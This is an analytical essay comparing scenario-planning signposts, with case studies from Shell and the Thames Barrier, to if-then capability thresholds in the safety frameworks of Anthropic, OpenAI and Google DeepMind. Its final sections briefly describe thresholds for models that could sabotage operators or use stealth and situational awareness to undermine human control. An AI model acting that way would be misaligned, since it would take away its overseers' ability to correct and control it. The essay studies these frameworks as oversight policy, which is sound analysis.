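# Scenario signposts compared with if-then safety commitments at AI labs

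## What scenario signposts and if-then commitments are

Scenario planning is a method of preparing for several possible futures. Planners in companies, armies and governments describe a handful of plausible futures, called scenarios, without forecasting which will happen, and test their plans against all of them. They often also choose signposts, which are observable events or measures that show which scenario is unfolding or that an assumption behind the plan is failing.

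Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have written similar rules for their own products. If a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability, specified protections must be in place. People in the field call these rules if-then commitments, and the labs publish them in documents generally known as safety frameworks.

Both practices are ways to commit to action when people cannot agree on what is coming. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a manual that the research institute RAND prepared for the US Army, advised planners to do what is needed now and watch for changes that will settle the remaining decisions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made a similar argument for AI labs in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It reasoned that a person who fears catastrophe soon and a person who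 thinks the worry is premature can both accept a conditional promise, because it halts development only where the danger appears.

### The terms, at a restaurant

Dewar's later book *Assumption-Based Planning*, which shares the manual's title, explains signposts with the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes that the guest is free on Friday, the restaurant has a table, and the evening stays warm and dry. Dewar calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan's success depends heavily on it, and vulnerable if events could overturn it. The assumption about the weather is both, so it is worth watching. A forecast on Friday morning of rain that evening is a signpost, and so is the guest saying no.

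Dewar does not specify a fixed response. With rain on the way, it may be time to postpone or to consider moving indoors. A stricter diner could make the rule precise. The two scenarios are a dry evening and a wet one. The threshold is the level past which the existing plan is no longer adequate, in this case enough rain to soak the table. Acting only at the threshold would be too late, because by then the food is wet and other people have taken the indoor tables. So the diner also needs a trigger, the reading of the signpost at which an agreed response must begin, such as a 40 percent chance of rain in the noon forecast.

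How far the trigger must come before the threshold depends on the lead time, the time needed to decide on a response and put it in place. If the restaurant needs three hours' notice to free an indoor table, a trigger that can only go off at seven in the evening comes too late. The default action is what happens after the trigger if nobody makes a further decision. If a diner books the patio and forgets to phone, the default is to sit outside in the rain. Booking indoors and planning to switch only on a dry forecast is a safer default, because a diner who forgets to phone at worst misses the view.

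"If the noon forecast gives a 40 percent chance of rain, then we eat inside" is an if-then commitment about a dinner. In an if-then commitment about AI, an evaluation takes the place of the forecast, and safeguards take the place of eating inside. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and an evaluation is a test or study that estimates what such a model can do. A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a capable model, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, or security around the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

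A capability threshold is a lab's written description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards. A crossing is a formal finding that a model has reached the threshold, or that the lab can no longer rule this out. The definition includes the second case because evaluations can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably exclude one. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., 2023) makes this point. A model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting.

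A safety framework is the document in which a lab sets out its thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision process. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) defines it as a risk management policy that outlines how a company intends to keep the potential risks of its frontier systems at an acceptable level.

### From RAND and Shell to signposts

Scenario work began with the study of nuclear war. In the late 1940s, according to strategy+business, Herman Kahn, then a young defence analyst at RAND, started telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. The oil company Shell brought the method into business. *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova, 2023) traces the long-term planning that Shell set up in 1965 to Kahn's approach. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell planners Newland and Alkema had sent senior executives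 the company's first oil-price scenarios by mid-1971, and Pierre Wack, who became the method's best-known practitioner, joined the effort around that time.

Scenario planning gained its reputation from the 1973 oil crisis. The Asian Productivity Organization's *Strategic Foresight* (2019), a training manual, credits scenarios with leaving Shell better prepared than its competitors. This account deserves some skepticism because it comes from practitioners describing their own field's founding success.

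Peter Schwartz, who later headed planning at Shell, made signposts part of the standard scenario-planning method. Mind Tools' summary of his book *The Art of the Long View* lists eight steps. The last is to select a few leading indicators and signposts and keep monitoring them, so that the organisation learns as early as possible which scenario is closest to events. O'Keefe (2000), in *Planning for Multiple Futures*, retells one of Schwartz's examples. Each spring in ancient Egypt, temple priests went upstream to check the colour of the Nile. Clear water meant that the White Nile dominated and the flood would be late and mild, with poor crops. Dark water from the Blue Nile meant a bountiful harvest, and green-brown water from the Atbara meant a catastrophically high flood.

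The other illustration comes from Schwartz's own time at Shell. Planners working on scenarios in which the price of natural gas might fall identified a few obscure Soviet politicians whose rise would probably signal an economic opening to the West. One was Mikhail Gorbachev. When he began to rise, Shell took it as a sign and avoided some disastrous investments. This is a participant's account of one signpost that worked, and it doesn't show how many others the same planners watched without result.

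### From Anthropic's first policy to a general form

The history in AI is much shorter. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. Level 2 covered models showing early signs of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic placed its own models of the time there. Level 3 would cover models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that showed low-level autonomous capabilities. Each higher level required stricter security and stricter release conditions. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would have to pause training temporarily. Anthropic's *Responsible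 Capability Scaling* calls this requirement perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

METR, then called ARC Evals, had originated the wider idea, and Anthropic thanked it for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. On 21 May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish such documents. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. They promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risk below the threshold.

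Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, described if-then commitments in general terms in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer delays deployment or development until the mitigations are in place. In the essay's acknowledgements, Karnofsky credits the name to another paper. Bengio and colleagues, in the version of their article that *Science* published in May 2024, had already urged companies to lay out "if-then" commitments to cover the period until regulation was complete.

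Karnofsky added a worked example. The "if" is that a model can interactively coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the essay's notes, this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. Karnofsky calls the model's ability a tripwire, which is another name for a capability threshold. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. The essay also allows for a "buffer", so the "then" can start when evaluations suggest the ability is near, before it is clearly present.

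If-then commitments spread quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025, though only nine of the frameworks contained capability thresholds and only eight gave conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes if-then commitments as a key part of such frameworks. But Anthropic (2026) dropped its unilateral promise to pause when it revised its framework in February 2026, and wrote that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

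### Five parts of a rule

A signpost with a response attached has the same five parts as an if-then commitment. The table compares the dinner with Shell's gas case and Karnofsky's example.

| Part | The diner | Shell's gas planners | A lab under Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is watched | The weather | The careers of a few Soviet politicians | Whether a model can coach a non-expert to a working weapon |
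| What level counts | 40 percent chance of rain | One of them starts to rise | A success rate of perhaps 10 percent |
| How it is read | The noon forecast | Political news | Evaluations, mostly far easier than the real task |
| Who judges | The diner | Shell | The lab, perhaps with outside auditors |
| What follows | A table indoors | A fresh look at gas investments | Strong safeguards, or no deployment |

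A threshold describes a fact about the world, such as rain on the table or a novice who succeeds, while a reading is the result an instrument gives. The two are easy to confuse. The diner's forecast at least predicts rain itself. A lab cannot run the experiment that its threshold describes, since that would mean making and releasing a weapon, so it has to infer the answer from safer and cheaper tests.

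Any one of the parts can be missing even when the others look sound. A level of forty percent is exact, but it doesn't help if each of the two diners thinks the other is checking the forecast. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that frameworks at five leading companies sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. The first gap concerns the level, and the other two concern the judge.

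METR drew up a similar list in 2023: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. It splits "what follows" into the protections a lab needs and its readiness to pause if they are late. Accountability includes naming a judge, but METR also wanted outsiders to be able to verify that the lab was keeping its promises and to criticise changes to them.

Scenario planners are often least specific about what to do when a signpost appears. A signpost in Dewar's sense indicates that managers need to act, but they may decide how when the time comes. With an if-then commitment, the lab specifies the action beforehand. Its capability threshold is used to monitor a single "load-bearing assumption", as planners call it, that the lab's present safeguards are enough for the model it is building.

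### Who controls the weather

The largest difference is in how the watcher relates to the thing being watched. Scenario planners mostly study what Asian Productivity Organization trainers call the contextual environment, the social, technological, economic and political forces outside an organisation. Dewar's method also includes "shaping actions", which make an assumption more likely to hold, as when the diner phones ahead to reserve a good table. But the diner cannot change the weather, and the forecaster has no stake in where anyone eats.

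A lab is more like the owner of the restaurant, who builds and installs stronger patio heaters every season and promises to put up fire screens before seating anyone if a heater can scorch the awning. The owner also decides where to measure the heat, and pays for the screens and for any evening the patio stays closed. Likewise, a lab trains the model, chooses the evaluations, and bears the cost of the safeguards and of any delay.

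The lab can also influence the result without falsifying anything. Karnofsky notes in his essay for the Carnegie Endowment that a model which appears to lack an ability may reveal it with different prompts, further training or better tools. A half-hearted test therefore gives a reassuring result, and the lab decides how much effort to put in. Dewar and colleagues warned in 1993 that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not be the product of a deliberate attempt to mislead. An army would most obviously suspect an enemy of this, but in a lab the people running the test have a reason to prefer one answer themselves.

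A lab can test its own model before release, prepare safeguards during training, and stop development, whereas a scenario planner cannot stop an oil shock. But a lab has no such control over its competitors' models and can only monitor them, as a planner monitors outside events. METR expected this to matter from the start and suggested that a framework might let a lab continue past its own limits if rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk, provided the lab openly declared that its scaling was no longer safe.

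## How scenario planners choose signposts and attach responses

Planners can choose signposts by starting from a scenario, an assumption in the current plan, or the point at which an existing measure stops working. Each starting point has its own method, and the methods differ most in how firmly they tie a response to a signpost.

### Starting from a story

Peter Schwartz chaired the Global Business Network, a consultancy that worked on scenarios with hundreds of organisations between 1987 and 2012. The Asian Productivity Organization drew most of its training manual from the network's techniques. The manual follows one client, a retailer of hardware and home improvement services, through the process.

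The retailer's teams built four scenarios and wrote a 500-word summary of each, told through the life of a typical customer. In "Scared Simple" the customer is a 45-year-old construction worker who struggles to find regular work. In "My Home Is My Castle" she is a 30-year-old technology executive buying her first home. The manual suggests building such stories from imagined headlines for each year from the present to the end of the scenario.

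The managers then asked what each future would mean for the business and how they might respond. For the Scared Simple scenario, they listed storage, emergency supplies, and partnerships with security and insurance firms. They also looked for robust options, meaning actions that make sense in every scenario, and chose three: a bigger presence in cities, products for older people, and an online community.

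Signposts, which the trainers also call indicators, come last. A planner can find candidates by going back through the imagined headlines and asking which would appear first. Signposts matter most to an organisation that has decided to wait, keeping a small stake in several futures until one looks more likely than the others, because it needs a way to know when to commit.

Yet the manual's worked example contains no indicators. The example ends with the board agreeing to push ahead with the robust options and invest in some experimental areas. The retailer knew what it might sell in hard times but had no agreed way to tell when they had begun.

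### Starting from an assumption

RAND's Assumption-Based Planning, as Dewar and colleagues set it out, starts with an existing plan. Planners first write down the plan's assumptions, including unstated ones, and pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. For each of these they choose signposts, then shaping actions, and finally hedging actions, which prepare the organisation in case the assumption fails.

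In an invented example, the hardware retailer moves into cities on the assumption that residents will keep doing their own repairs. The assumption is load-bearing because the new branches lose money without those customers, and it is vulnerable because large landlords could take over the repairs and buy their supplies wholesale. A useful signpost would be the number of large landlords in a city who sign national supply contracts. The retailer could run free repair classes for tenants as a shaping action and take short leases on the new branches as a hedging action.

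The retailer has to sign the short lease now, before any landlord has acted. Hedging is attractive because part of the response is already in place when the signpost appears. But a short lease only preserves the option to leave, and the method doesn't require anyone to decide beforehand how many landlords must act before the retailer leaves.

### Starting from the point of failure

In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a stricter method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways and illustrated it with water management in the Rhine delta. The planner works out the conditions under which each measure would no longer meet its objective. Haasnoot and colleagues call this threshold an adaptation tipping point.

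A flood wall might be adequate until the sea has risen 50 cm above today's level. That limit is the same in every scenario, so people who disagree about how fast the sea will rise can still agree on it. The scenarios differ only in when the sea reaches the limit, which takes about 62 years at 8 mm a year and about 42 years at 12 mm a year.

The planner next lists the measures that could replace the current one, such as a higher wall, a barrier across the river or moving people away. Each can fail at a different point, and choosing one may rule out another. The possible sequences are drawn like a metro map, with transfer stations where one measure replaces another. The planner picks a preferred route and sets a trigger ahead of each transfer, so the response is already planned when the sign appears.

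Planners for London used a similar method. Reeder and Ranger explain in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* that the planners first looked for the water levels at which the city's flood defences would no longer be adequate. These included the limit of the existing walls, the level at which the Thames Barrier (the city's main flood gate) would fall below its target standard of protection, and the engineering limit of a modified barrier. If mean sea level rose five metres, protecting London in its current form would become difficult, and some retreat might be necessary.

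The planners compared possible routes against climate projections only after this. Their upper estimate for the rise in extreme water levels by 2100 was at first 4.2 metres. Later modelling lowered it to 2.7 metres, with a most likely rise of 90 cm. According to Reeder and Ranger, the revision did not change the recommendations for near-term decisions.

The method needs something that planners can measure and a level at which it does harm. Planners of sea walls have both. Business planners tend to stay with stories, partly because it is much harder to measure something like consumer anxiety and say how much of it would close a hardware shop.

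### What makes a signpost worth watching

Whichever method produces it, a signpost should be observable, timely, reliable and diagnostic.

A signpost is observable if someone can check whether it has happened. A 10 percent rise in door lock sales within a year is observable, but "consumers grow anxious" is not. A signpost is timely if it appears while there is still time to act. *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* (Schoemaker and Phadnis, 2025), an article in the Winter 2026 issue of *MIT Sloan Management Review*, gives the example of rainfall high on a mountain, which foreshadows a flood in the valley.

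Reliability means that different people would read a signpost the same way, and that noise or wishful thinking would not change the reading much. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a submarine captain returning to port on 7 December 1941 who heard muffled explosions from the shore and assumed that a crew was blasting a new road out of Pearl Harbor. The sound was loud enough to notice, but he interpreted it as he would have in peacetime.

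A sign is diagnostic if it is likely in one scenario and unlikely in the others. This is the easiest test to overlook, because any sign that fits a story feels like evidence for it. The likelihood ratio measures how diagnostic a sign is by dividing the chance of seeing it in one scenario by the chance of seeing it in another. Here are two possible signs for the hardware retailer, with made-up figures.

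| Sign | Chance in Scared Simple | Chance in My Home Is My Castle | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock sales rise 10 percent in a year | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Purchases on credit double in a year | 60% | 10% | 6 |

Suppose the retailer considers only these two scenarios and initially thinks them equally likely, which is odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. A rise in lock sales raises the probability of Scared Simple only from 50 to 57 percent, because both anxious people and technology executives with new houses buy locks. If credit purchases double, the probability rises from 50 to 86 percent. If they do not double, the ratio is 40 percent over 90 percent, and the probability falls from 50 to 31 percent.

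The initial probability also matters. If the retailer had thought Scared Simple only 10 percent likely, the doubling of credit would raise that to 40 percent, still less likely than not. A response to that sign should be cheap or easy to reverse, unless being caught unprepared would be ruinous.

It is easy to count the same event twice with this arithmetic. Credit purchases and late payments may both follow from one round of layoffs, so multiplying their ratios exaggerates the evidence. It is also easy to forget that the ratio compares only the scenarios somebody has written. Shell's planners had treated Gorbachev's rise as a signpost and profited from it, but Schoemaker and Phadnis list Shell, the Pentagon and Gorbachev himself among those who failed to anticipate the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989. Schoemaker and Phadnis suggest collecting the signals that fit none of the official scenarios,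 since several such signals together may mean that the scenarios need revising.

### How early the trigger must come

A diagnostic sign is of little use if it arrives too late. *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* (Ramsbottom and Reeder, 2008) describes how the London planners dealt with this. They monitor an indicator, estimate how fast it is changing, and project when it will reach the threshold. They then subtract the lead time from that date to find the latest moment to commit, which they call the decision point.

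The same reasoning gives a trigger in the indicator's own units. Suppose the planner commits to a new wall when the sea has risen by some amount. While the builders work, the sea goes on rising, by the rate of change multiplied by the lead time. The reading at the start plus this further rise must not exceed the threshold, and a careful planner leaves some margin below it. So:

trigger = threshold − (rate of change × lead time) − margin

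Suppose the wall that is inadequate at 50 cm has a lead time of 20 years and no margin. At 8 mm a year, the sea rises 16 cm during the work, so the trigger is 34 cm. At 12 mm a year, it rises 24 cm, and the trigger is 26 cm. These rates are illustrative and well above recent experience on the Thames. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, reports in its monitoring review *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) that the sea at Southend, near the river's mouth, rose about 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. At that rate, the trigger would be about 43 cm.

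If the planner expects 8 mm a year and waits for 34 cm before acting, but the sea rises at 12 mm a year, the water reaches 50 cm after just over 13 years. The city then spends nearly seven years behind an inadequate wall while construction finishes. A margin of 8 cm would have covered the error, because the two rates differ by that much over 20 years. Ramsbottom and Reeder handle uncertainty similarly, drawing a band around the projected line and using its faster edge to set the decision point. They also warn that the rate is unlikely to stay constant.

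The lead time should also include the interval between checks. If officials check only every five years and a reading falls just under the trigger, they won't respond until the next check, by which time the sea will have risen another 4 cm at the slower rate or 6 cm at the faster one.

If the sea rose 25 mm a year, it would rise the full 50 cm during construction, so the trigger would be zero and the planner would have to commit today. Planners can face the same problem with anything that grows quickly while responses stay slow, as AI capabilities may.

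A large margin may mean building something that turns out not to be needed, so it is often better to shorten the lead time. If the planner designs the wall and secures the land in advance, cutting the remaining work from 20 years to 12, the trigger at 12 mm a year moves from 26 cm to about 36 cm. The London planners wanted to do something similar by safeguarding land for defences they might never build and giving new defences foundations strong enough to support more height later.

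### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

After the North Sea flood of 1953, the Thames Barrier and related improvements took 30 years to plan and build. The defences protect about 1.4 million people. The barrier's designers relied on climate assumptions from the early 1970s. GIZ (2024), the German development agency, puts the lead time for another major change to the defences at 20 to 30 years, and gives this as one reason for starting a long-term review well before the barrier wore out. Work on the long-term plan began in 2003, and the Environment Agency and its partners published it in 2012.

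Operators close the barrier when forecasters expect a tide that would spill over the walls upriver in London. As the sea rises, they have to start closing it for ordinary high tides too. Each closure leaves less time for maintenance, and the Environment Agency warns that closing the barrier too often may make it less reliable, so the plan limits closures, currently to an average of 50 a year. The response is to raise the walls upriver so that operators can let higher tides through. The limit is partly a judgement about how much maintenance time is enough, and in 2008 Ramsbottom and Reeder were still using a limit of 70.

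The Agency follows ten indicators, which it divides into 27 sub-indicators. They include sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the walls, the barrier's operations, the number of people and properties at risk, and habitat. Every five years the Agency checks whether the estuary is changing as the plan expected, and every ten years it revises the plan. The Agency promised the first full revision for 2022 but published it in April 2023.

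Several organisations contribute to the readings. For the ten-year review, the University of Southampton extracted the long-term rise from tide-gauge records, and the Met Office reviewed the findings on sea level, extreme water levels and river flows. An advisory group, which included members from the Climate Change Committee, the Port of London Authority and a water company, commented on the draft. The Agency then draws up recommendations, agrees them with its partners and consults the public. The Agency is therefore the main judge, but outsiders can see and dispute its measurements.

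Annual closures are a noisy signpost. Operators closed the barrier five times or fewer in most years, but 50 times between mid-2013 and mid-2014. Anyone who had tied the response to a single year's count would have started raising walls in 2014, yet by 2020 the Agency still found no statistically significant increase in closures. The limit therefore applies to an average, and the Agency predicts when closures will reach it from the projected height of ordinary spring tides, which is steadier.

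The ten-year review changed several dates, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences upriver of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Raise defences downriver of the barrier | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time to plan the downriver work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Decide what will replace or upgrade the barrier | by 2050 | by 2040 |
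| Have the chosen option working | by 2070 | by 2070 |

The upriver date moved because the Agency changed its estimates, although it found that the sea was rising at about the rate in the original plan. It adopted the highest sea-level scenario in the Met Office's 2018 projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and raised its baseline for ordinary spring tides. It also lowered its baseline for storm tides, which alone would have allowed a later date for the first round of work downriver. Revised estimates can therefore move a trigger in either direction even when the sea is rising as expected.

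Lead times account for the other changes. After ten years of running the plan, the Agency had revised its view of how long people take to act at least as much as its view of the sea. London still needs a new or upgraded barrier by 2070, but the Agency moved the decision from 2050 to 2040, leaving 30 years instead of 20. It says this is enough time for planning and approval before construction. It also at least doubled the planning time for the downriver defences.

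One indicator, the share of fixed defences at or above their target condition, had already fallen short. It dropped from 98.6 percent at the five-year review to 97.5 percent at the ten-year review, below the Agency's target of 98 percent. The Agency promised to give priority to the substandard walls in its care, but it maintains only 12 percent of the defences, or 39 percent by length. It has to work with other owners on the rest. An Act of 1879 lets it enforce repairs in London, but it has no express power to do so further out.

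Responses to signposts also need funding. A date in the Thames Estuary 2100 plan obliges officials to make a decision, but it does not release money or start construction. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, around 50 percent more than the 2012 estimate, and notes that the teams who monitor the estuary need funding too.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the plan's dates may be too late. According to The Greenwich Wire (2026), senior Agency officials had told ministers that London might need a new barrier between 2050 and 2060, because operators were using the gates more than expected. A replacement could take 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. A 30-year build would require a decision between 2020 and 2030, but the date in the published plan is 2040. Publicly, the Agency said only that it was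 "actively assessing options", including replacement.

The report is based on what officials told a newspaper, and the closure counts do not obviously support it. The barrier was nearing its 200th closure at the start of 2021, and by August 2026 the total was a little over 221, according to Rosanes in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*. That is about four closures a year, but the officials reportedly expect 50 a year by 2035. If they are right, the barrier will reach its limit 15 years before the deadline for raising the upriver walls, work that is supposed to keep closures down. Rosanes adds that some people inside the Agency doubt whether raising the walls is feasible, given how many landowners would have to take part.

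### Whether anyone keeps watching

The Thames plan is unusual because so much of how it works is public. There is no good count of how many scenario exercises produce signposts, how many organisations still check them a few years later, or how many have agreed on a response.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, says there are arguably as many methods as practitioners, and cites the researcher Thomas Chermack, who says outcomes are hard to study because consultants usually customise the exercise for each client, and the time spans and settings vary. The adaptation pathways method has a clearer structure but not much more evidence behind it. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2018) quote an earlier finding that "very little work" had evaluated how people use pathways or whether they help decision-makers.

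The remaining evidence is mostly cases from practitioners. Schoemaker and Phadnis say that many organisations fail to absorb the lessons of scenario work into their decisions, and they support this with examples they know first-hand. In one, Shell ignored an early scenario that anticipated the tripling of oil prices, because a small group of planners in London had developed the scenarios without involving enough top leaders. This fits poorly with the usual story that scenarios had prepared Shell for the 1973 oil crisis. At a large American transport company, managers who had enjoyed debating the future of electric trucks were reluctant to show their scenarios to senior executives because they feared the scenarios would look like fiction. At a city water utility, most operational managers did not know what to do with the scenarios that planners gave them. When somebody proposed another exercise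 ten years later, few people were interested.

All three efforts failed before they could test a signpost. The people who would have had to respond were absent, embarrassed or baffled. These cases don't show how common failure is, because Schoemaker founded a scenario-planning company and the failures neatly support the practices the article recommends.

The evidence from successes has the same limits. Around 2011, a chemical producer that the article calls Alchemy tested its Asia-Pacific supply chain strategy against four scenarios, working with supply chain leaders from 18 business units. By mid-2014 it had made good progress on the initiatives that suited most of the scenarios and was suspending those that suited only one. The exercise also made managers more alert to signs such as the slowdown in China. This is evidence that a scenario exercise can still shape decisions three years later,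 but it doesn't show that anyone had set a trigger in advance.

The article's closest example of ongoing monitoring is at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces with everything except weapons. Each quarter, 15 experts rated the relevance of signals from a list of about 100 in five categories. The agency cut the list to the 20 or 30 that seemed to matter most, and experts and managers debated those. The system picked up early signs that businesses were slowing their adoption of radio tags for tracking goods, and the agency adjusted its logistics strategy sooner as a result. The agency had settled who would review the signals, when they would do it and how their findings would reach managers, but managers still had to work out a response after a signal arrived. In some famine and flood schemes, by contrast, a warning releases money that donors have already set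 aside.

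## What the labs' thresholds say and whether outsiders could observe them

Outsiders can hold a lab to an if-then commitment only if they can find out whether its condition has been met. This can be difficult because AI labs' commitments depend on the abilities of models that sometimes only their own staff have used. By contrast, when a donor promises to pay out on a flood warning, the people downstream can read the same river gauge as the donor.

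The labs with the strongest public models set their thresholds in three documents: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July; OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version; and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), whose version 3.1 appeared in April.

OpenAI plans to change its Preparedness Framework. In August, it wrote that it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Axios reports that most of the text dates back to 2023 (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). But OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it classified a new model called Astra (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal duties in California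 and the European Union. When it published that document in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

### The wording now in force

The three labs describe nearly the same danger from biological and chemical weapons in different words. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to get and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI's "High" threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known threat. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novice could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the level for these weapons if it gives people with low or medium resources enough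 extra help, or uplift, to add to the expected harm at a severe scale.

The labs also compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI uses 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best models of 2023. Any fixed baseline is useful because if a lab compared each model only with its predecessor, a long series of small steps might never look significant.

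Anthropic's unusually detailed threshold for novel weapons concerns those that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities could use the model in place of a specialist whose expertise is shared by perhaps a few hundred people in the world. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that completes the whole process itself once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

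OpenAI is more specific than the others about cyberattacks. A model reaches its High threshold if it can attack reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish, or automatically find and exploit flaws that matter in real operations. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. Google DeepMind has a single cyber level, again defined by expected harm. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

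The labs have less settled ways of describing models that might act against their operators. Anthropic's threshold applies if people rely heavily on a model and give it access to sensitive assets, and the model could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Google DeepMind has a new, lower kind of threshold, called a "tracked" level, for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the lab cannot rule out serious damage to human control. OpenAI keeps most of these abilities in "research categories", which have no thresholds yet.

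### Descriptions, quantities and rates

Most of these thresholds describe capabilities. They can be precise about who receives help, the baseline and the size of the harm, but still define the amount of help only with a word such as "significantly" or "meaningful". Suppose a trial finds that 5 percent of science graduates complete a hazardous laboratory procedure without a model and 8 percent complete it with one. Two honest readers could disagree about whether that is significant help, because the success rate has risen by three percentage points but also by 60 percent in relative terms.

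A measured quantity is harder to dispute because different people can take the same reading. Lawmakers use the amount of computation in training to decide which models their rules cover. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated improvements. These figures determine when someone must look for a dangerous ability, but they don't show whether the model has it.

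OpenAI and Google DeepMind do set some numerical thresholds for the abilities themselves, but neither company's framework includes the numbers. OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores the company chooses in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds", which are triggers in the planners' sense because they are meant to be reached before a model reaches a critical level.

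The remaining type of threshold requires a judgment about the rate of progress in AI research, where the labs fear that models will speed up the development of better models. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies if people have used a model to speed up AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. OpenAI and Anthropic specify how much faster progress must be.

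### What doubled progress means

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably involve automated research.

The policy includes an example of doubled progress. In a baseline year, a lab uses 3 times as much computing power, and better algorithms make that power 3 times as effective. The gains multiply to a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubled progress fits two such years of gains into one, so the yearly scale-up becomes 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

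If progress multiplies effective scale by g in a year, progress at twice that rate multiplies it by g². Twice the baseline rate therefore means an 81-fold year. Doubling the 9 to 18 would make the year only about 1.3 times as fast as the baseline, since ln 18 divided by ln 9 is about 1.3.

The test is demanding. If AI speeds up work on algorithms while the supply of chips grows as before, computing power still rises 3-fold, so algorithms must improve 27-fold for a combined 81-fold gain. That is three ordinary years of algorithmic gains in one year. Anthropic therefore distinguishes doubling the rate of progress from doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress much less.

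Anthropic compares the new rate with the rate it would have expected and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

Because the threshold compares progress with past rates, AI tools could double a lab's rate of progress without the lab crossing it. Suppose progress would have slowed to a 3-fold scale-up a year without the tools, but they keep it at its past rate of 9-fold. The tools have doubled the rate, because a 9-fold scale-up equals two successive 3-fold ones. Anthropic confirms this reading, reasoning that a steady trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement.

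OpenAI chose a much higher multiple than Anthropic's for its Critical threshold. One way to meet it is to make an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. In Anthropic's example, progress at five times the baseline rate would mean a yearly scale-up of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. The two companies measure different things, so the comparison is rough, but a lab could pass Anthropic's multiple long before it reached OpenAI's.

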